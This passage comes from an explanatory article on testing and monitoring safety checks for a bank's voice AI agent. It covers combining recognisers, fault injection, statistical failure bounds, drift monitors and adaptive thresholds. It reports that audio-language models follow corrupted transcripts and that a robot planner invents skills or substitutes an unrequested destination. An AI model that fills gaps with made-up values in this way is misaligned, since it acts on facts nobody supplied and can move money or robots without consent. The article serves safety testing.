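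With 1,000 calls a day, 20 of them forbidden, stopping a call when either check flags it prevents about two more false passes but also stops about 29 more honest callers. If each stopped call costs 8 dollars to hand over and each false pass costs 300, the bank spends about 245 dollars a day to prevent about 640 dollars of losses. If a false pass cost less than about 115 dollars, the second check wouldn't be worth it.

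The bank also needs a rule for when two sources conflict. Speech engineers often combine recognisers by voting on each word. This works because different recognisers tend to make different errors, as *MOVER* (2025) explains. In *Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (2025), combining several recognisers usually reduced the error rate. But the single transcript that voting produces doesn't show where the recognisers disagreed, and a safety check needs that information. If one recogniser outputs 900 and another outputs 1,900, the agent should ask the caller to type the amount.

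The right rule may differ for consent. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a system in which one recogniser sometimes produced words when the other had correctly detected silence. The developers added a rule that the system outputs nothing if the stronger recogniser detects silence. A bank could similarly require both recognisers to detect a "yes" before it sends money. It should also treat an unavailable source as missing evidence, never as agreement.

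Asking a language model to settle the disagreement is risky. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models a recording and a transcript with one changed detail, such as a number or a "not". Billa warned the models that the transcript might be wrong and told them to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the transcript in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When both sources were text, the models followed the wrong one in only 1.6% and 0.9% of cases.

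These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the instructions had a large effect. In English and Japanese, requiring Gemini to transcribe the audio first raised its reliance on the wrong text from 19% to 33%, while describing the supplied transcript as deliberately corrupted reduced it to 3.8%. The safest design is to withhold the transcript from the audio check until the check has given its own answer. Ordinary code can then compare the two amounts and, if they differ, ask the caller.

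## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

To measure how often its whole system lets a forbidden transfer through, a bank has to test the recogniser, the agent and the safety checks together on the kinds of errors that will occur in use. Testing each part separately could still leave that rate unknown.

### Injecting errors on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately giving a system faulty input and recording what it does. The bank could do it like this:

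1. Collect recordings of calls for which someone has written down the correct facts, including many requests above the limit.
2. Freeze everything after the recogniser, including the model's settings and the starting account balances.
3. Run each call with its correct transcript.
4. Run it again with one kind of error, such as a wrong amount, a lost "don't", an invented "yes" or a daily total reset to zero.
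5. Run it with several errors at once, in combinations that appear in the bank's own logs.
6. For every run, count false passes, false alarms, questions and fallback actions.

The bank needs all four counts, because an agent that questions every caller may have few false passes and still be unusable.

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar paired test with strict scoring. In its example, a caller wants a package sent to "fifteen Oak Street", and the tester replaces "fifteen" with silence. The agent fails if it guesses the number, even correctly, or if it places a wrong order and later cancels it. A bank should likewise fail an agent that correctly guesses 900. The example leaves the caller's later replies clean, which makes the test easier than a real call, since a bad phone line would also garble the caller's answer to a question.

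The bank should score each run by checking the bank's ledger. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) points out that a correct tool call doesn't show what happened afterwards, and that a silent agent may still have carried out a task in the background.

Editing a transcript shows exactly which error caused a failure, while adding noise to the audio and rerunning the recogniser produces more realistic mixtures of errors. Tests with synthetic voices may be too easy. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) measured a word error rate of 17.1% on questions in a synthetic Nigerian accent and 28.9% on 500 recordings of real Nigerian-accented speech. The real recordings had different content, so the voices explain only part of the gap.

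### One error at a time, then together

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, show why the bank should test errors both separately and together. They gave three audio-native agents 114 customer-service tasks for a shop. They added noise, accents and turn-taking problems, such as interruptions, one at a time and then all at once. The table gives the change in completed tasks, in percentage points:

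| Agent | Completed on clean calls | Noise | Accents | Turn-taking | Sum of the three | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | −4 | −1 | −11 | −16 | −15 |
| OpenAI | 71% | −4 | −11 | −14 | −29 | −26 |
| xAI | 48% | −2 | −18 | +4 | −16 | −10 |

Adding up the separate effects works well for Google but overstates xAI's loss. With 114 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and xAI's gain from interruptions probably is. The agents are about a year old, and the test measured task completion, not safety.

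Errors can also do more harm together than separately. Suppose the recogniser gets the amount wrong and the agent asks the caller to confirm it. Asking would normally catch the mistake, but if the recogniser also transcribes a "yes" that the caller never said, the agent would treat the wrong amount as approved.

### Why clean text overstates safety

Testing the bank's check with typed requests would show a 5% miss rate instead of 12.5%, because typed requests always contain the decisive word.

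Clean text can also mislead a team choosing between designs. Bao compared four ways of finding documents to answer a question, using the same documents and answering model for each. On one set of clean questions, the most complex design scored 0.730 out of 1 and a simpler one scored 0.711. With Nigerian-accented speech, the scores were 0.588 and 0.595, so the complex design lost its advantage.

Bao concludes that complex designs amplify recognition errors, but the evidence is mixed. On another set of questions, the most complex of the four designs lost 0.195 and the simplest lost 0.137. The complex design had a much higher clean score, so the two lost almost the same share of it, 30% and 29%, and the complex design still scored highest.

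Comparisons between text and voice can also exaggerate the problem. Ray and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while the voice agents completed 31% to 51% on clean calls. But GPT-4.1, an older text model, completed 54%, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the models' abilities. A bank should compare the same system's results on correct and faulty transcripts.

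A team can make faulty transcripts for testing by converting typed requests to speech and back, as in *AudioGuard*. If it also trains the check on transcripts made this way, it should test with a different voice generator and speech recogniser. Otherwise, the test will mostly repeat errors from the training data.

### A fault-injection test with robots

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu and colleagues used fault injection to test whether a language-model planner needs enforced rules or only good instructions. In the first test, run in simulation, a drone searched for a victim and a rover drove to the position the drone reported. The second test used a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with software standing in for the hardware. Each test had 12 ordinary missions and 8 with an injected fault.

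| Set-up | Faulty steps sent, drone and rover | Faulty steps sent, humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without a list of robot skills | 53% | 94% |
| Planner with the list | 23% | 29% |
| Planner with the list and workflow rules | 23% | 26% |
| The same planner, with rules enforced before each step | 0% | 0% |

In the drone test, the list of skills produced the whole improvement from 53% to 23%, and adding the workflow rules to the prompt changed nothing. With enforcement, the system blocked all eight faulty steps and no valid ones. Without it, the system sent out all eight, and six moved a robot. Liu and colleagues also ran identical plans for the second crew through both versions. The system sent out nine faulty steps out of 35 without enforcement and none with it.

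One fault replaced the victim's position with "not a number". When told that the coordinate was corrupted, the planner could take an approximate position from the surrounding text and send the rover there. The enforcing software read the position directly from the drone's published data and refused to move the rover. The paper doesn't report how often the planner guessed. Its description suggests that the six faults that moved a robot all involved unavailable robots or forbidden destinations, so a guessed position probably never moved the rover in this test.

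The planner made a similar substitution when asked to carry a cube to a "rooftop helipad" that didn't exist. Without the list of skills, it invented a skill, which is easy to detect. With the full instructions, it chose "dropoff", a real location that nobody had requested. A bank's agent might likewise fill in a missing amount from the caller's last transfer. The check should therefore read the amount from the recogniser's record and treat a missing amount as missing, even if the agent supplies one.

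The 0% is limited evidence because the faults broke conditions that the enforcing software was written to check. It shows that the code works, but not that its list of conditions is complete. Both perception faults left the rover without a usable position, and no test used a wrong but plausible one. The permitted area was 16 m across in each direction, so a reported position could be 9 m off and still pass. A better test would shift the reported position by 1, 3 and 9 m and record where the rover went.

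### How many trials are enough

Eight successes out of eight also leave a lot of room for failure. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. The approximation is poor for very small tests. For eight trials, it gives 37.5%, while the exact bound is 31%. So despite the robot test's results, enforcement could still miss three in ten faults of the same kinds.

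A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials. If the team fixes the fault, it has a new system and should start counting again.

The trials must also be independent, and each must contain a forbidden request. Replaying 100 recordings 30 times each doesn't amount to 3,000 independent trials, because the same voices and phone lines recur. A sample of 3,000 ordinary calls to the bank would include only about 60 forbidden requests. If the check caught all 60, the bank could claim only that the check misses fewer than 5% of forbidden requests.

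Rare, severe errors are out of reach for this method. To show that a disastrous transfer happens in fewer than one call in a million, the bank would need three million calls without one, or more than eight years at 1,000 calls a day. Fault injection can shorten this by splitting the risk in two:

P(harm) = P(fault) × P(harm if the fault occurs).

Suppose a particular fault doesn't occur in 3,000 real calls, and the system handles it safely in all 300 trials that inject it. The upper bounds are then 0.1% for how often the fault occurs and 1% for how often the system mishandles it, so this fault causes harm in at most one call in 100,000. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which leaves at least 90% confidence in the combined result. Testing this directly at the same confidence would take about 230,000 calls.

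The calculation covers only the faults that somebody thought of, and it assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones. For the worst outcomes, the bank should also limit the damage, for example by holding every large payment for an hour. These statistical assumptions fail when people choose inputs to defeat the check, so a good test result is weak evidence of how well the check will handle such inputs.

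### What makes earlier results out of date

Like calibration, test results can go out of date when the recogniser, the callers or the background noise changes.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. Either can cause the same change in the data, and detecting that change doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. The paper's method reproduces both kinds of change on labelled data to estimate how well the model currently performs and how much a repair would help.

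A bank can run a simple check by replaying the same 500 recordings every night. If the transcripts change, something in the software has changed. If they stay the same but confidence scores on live calls fall, a change in the callers or their phone lines is the more likely cause.

The check can also change what customers request. Once they learn that transfers above 1,000 dollars trigger verification, more of them may ask for 950. The bank discovers the correct amount when the agent asks about it, but often not when the check lets a transfer through, so recalibrating only on questioned calls would leave out the false passes. Auditing 20 randomly chosen approved transfers a day would give the bank 600 a month. If all 600 were correct, that would support an error rate below 0.5%.

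*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circular dependency for a car and a pedestrian. The car's safety margin depends on how pedestrians move, but pedestrians react to how the car drives. The method collects data under the current driving policy, calibrates a margin, and then adds the largest change that the next policy could cause in a pedestrian's path. If the measured margin is 1.2 m and the new policy could shift the path by 0.3 m, the car starts with 1.5 m and measures again. This requires a safe starting margin and a known limit on how strongly people react, and that limit is hard to establish for real pedestrians.

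### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold once. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes it after every case. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give the rule as

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α).

Here α is the target miss rate, η is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore stays level when there are nine successes for every miss.

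If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold starts in that range, the number of misses never differs from the target by more than (1 + η) ÷ η, which is 21 here. After 1,000 calls, there will be between 79 and 121 misses, however the calls change. This bound doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average and gives no separate guarantee for forbidden requests.

Controlling the average tightly makes coverage less steady from call to call when nothing is changing. Over 10,000 stable calls, even a perfectly calibrated method would vary by about 30 misses through chance alone. To stay within 21, the adaptive rule has to keep enlarging and shrinking its sets to cancel out that variation. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this problem if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases. Their method uses ordinary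 conformal sets and overrides them only when needed to stay within the limit.

*Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the costs of AI agents, calibrated a threshold on short conversations and used it on long ones. The fixed threshold covered 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so it rejected work needlessly. An adaptive threshold brought coverage back to 90.0%. In a safety check, the same correction would cause more misses, so a bank might prefer to let the threshold tighten automatically but have a person approve any loosening.

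The rule also needs the true answer for each case, and a bank may learn it only when a customer complains weeks later. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound on how far off the average can be when answers arrive late. With the same step size and answers up to 1,000 calls late, the bound is 10 percentage points after 10,000 calls and 1 point after 100,000.

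That bound assumes the bank eventually gets every answer. If staff can follow up only some calls, Wang and Simeone's method picks those calls at random and gives each answer extra weight to account for the rest. The average error still approaches the target, but usually more slowly. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delay can also make the threshold overshoot, because the system makes several more predictions before it sees the effect of a correction.

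A delay matters more when conditions change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, examine the ratio between the delay and the time for which past errors remain informative. This ratio strongly predicted performance in one kind of simulated data but was less reliable in two others. For the bank, an answer that arrives an hour late is still useful if the errors come from a network fault that lasts all day, but not if they come from the noise of a passing train.

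Some methods called "adaptive" don't follow changes over time. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) uses a larger error margin when the robot being followed is near the edge of the camera's view. The method succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated runs, compared with 73 for a single strict margin. But it calibrates the margins only once, so they wouldn't grow if the lens became dirty.

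### Detecting harmful drift

A drift monitor raises an alarm when errors rise, but the correct labels needed to measure errors are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 4% on unlabelled calls, and 5% on a hand-labelled sample where the true rate is 7%. The monitor adds the 2-point difference to the 4% and estimates a rate of 6%.

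The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, by default to 25% in the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee quick detection. In one test, questions to a language model became harder at step 200 and the average error passed its limit at step 280, but the alarm came at around step 500. Each step had one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones, so the model answered about 3,500 questions between passing the limit and the alarm. A monitor that used only the true labels took until about step 530.

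The monitor also averages errors over the whole period since release, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent rise. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, the average doesn't pass 4% until the 34th bad day, even if the bank knows the daily rates exactly. Restarting the monitor each month would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that needs no new labels and controls false alarms. However, it is guaranteed to detect harmful changes only under certain assumptions about the kind of change. A bank that can't check those assumptions still needs its random audit.

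### A release record for the bank agent

An alarm is useful only if someone has to act on it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent drift detectors for lacking any link to a response procedure. The bank can supply one in a release record that states what it claims about the system and who must respond when a claim stops holding. The figures here are illustrative:

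| Claim | Evidence | Threshold for action | Owner | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of requests above the limit skip verification | No failures in 300 separate recordings from real phone lines | One false pass in the random audit | Head of payment risk | The recogniser, phone system or mix of callers changes |
| Fewer than 0.1% of unanswered confirmation questions lead to a payment | No payments in 3,000 varied tests with silence, noise and mumbling | One payment without consent | Voice product manager | The recogniser, speech detector or question changes |
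| The check stops fewer than 3% of permitted transfers | 20 stopped in 1,000 test calls | More than 3% in a week | Head of customer service | Confidence scores or thresholds change |
| Every payment counts towards the daily limit | Tests with dropped calls and every tool that sends money | One mismatch with the ledger | Payments engineering lead | A tool or the record of transfers changes |
| Staff can handle a sudden rise in handovers | A trial with 60 handovers an hour | A wait of more than ten minutes | Call-centre manager | Staffing or the handover rule changes |
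| No claim that the system detects coaching | Transcripts leave out nearly all second voices | Any sign of coaching from another source | Head of fraud prevention | The bank adds an audio check |

Each owner needs the authority to restrict the agent without waiting for a meeting. The record should state what happens between a trigger and a successful retest. For instance, if the supplier replaces the speech recogniser, callers could type their amounts until the new version passes the retest.
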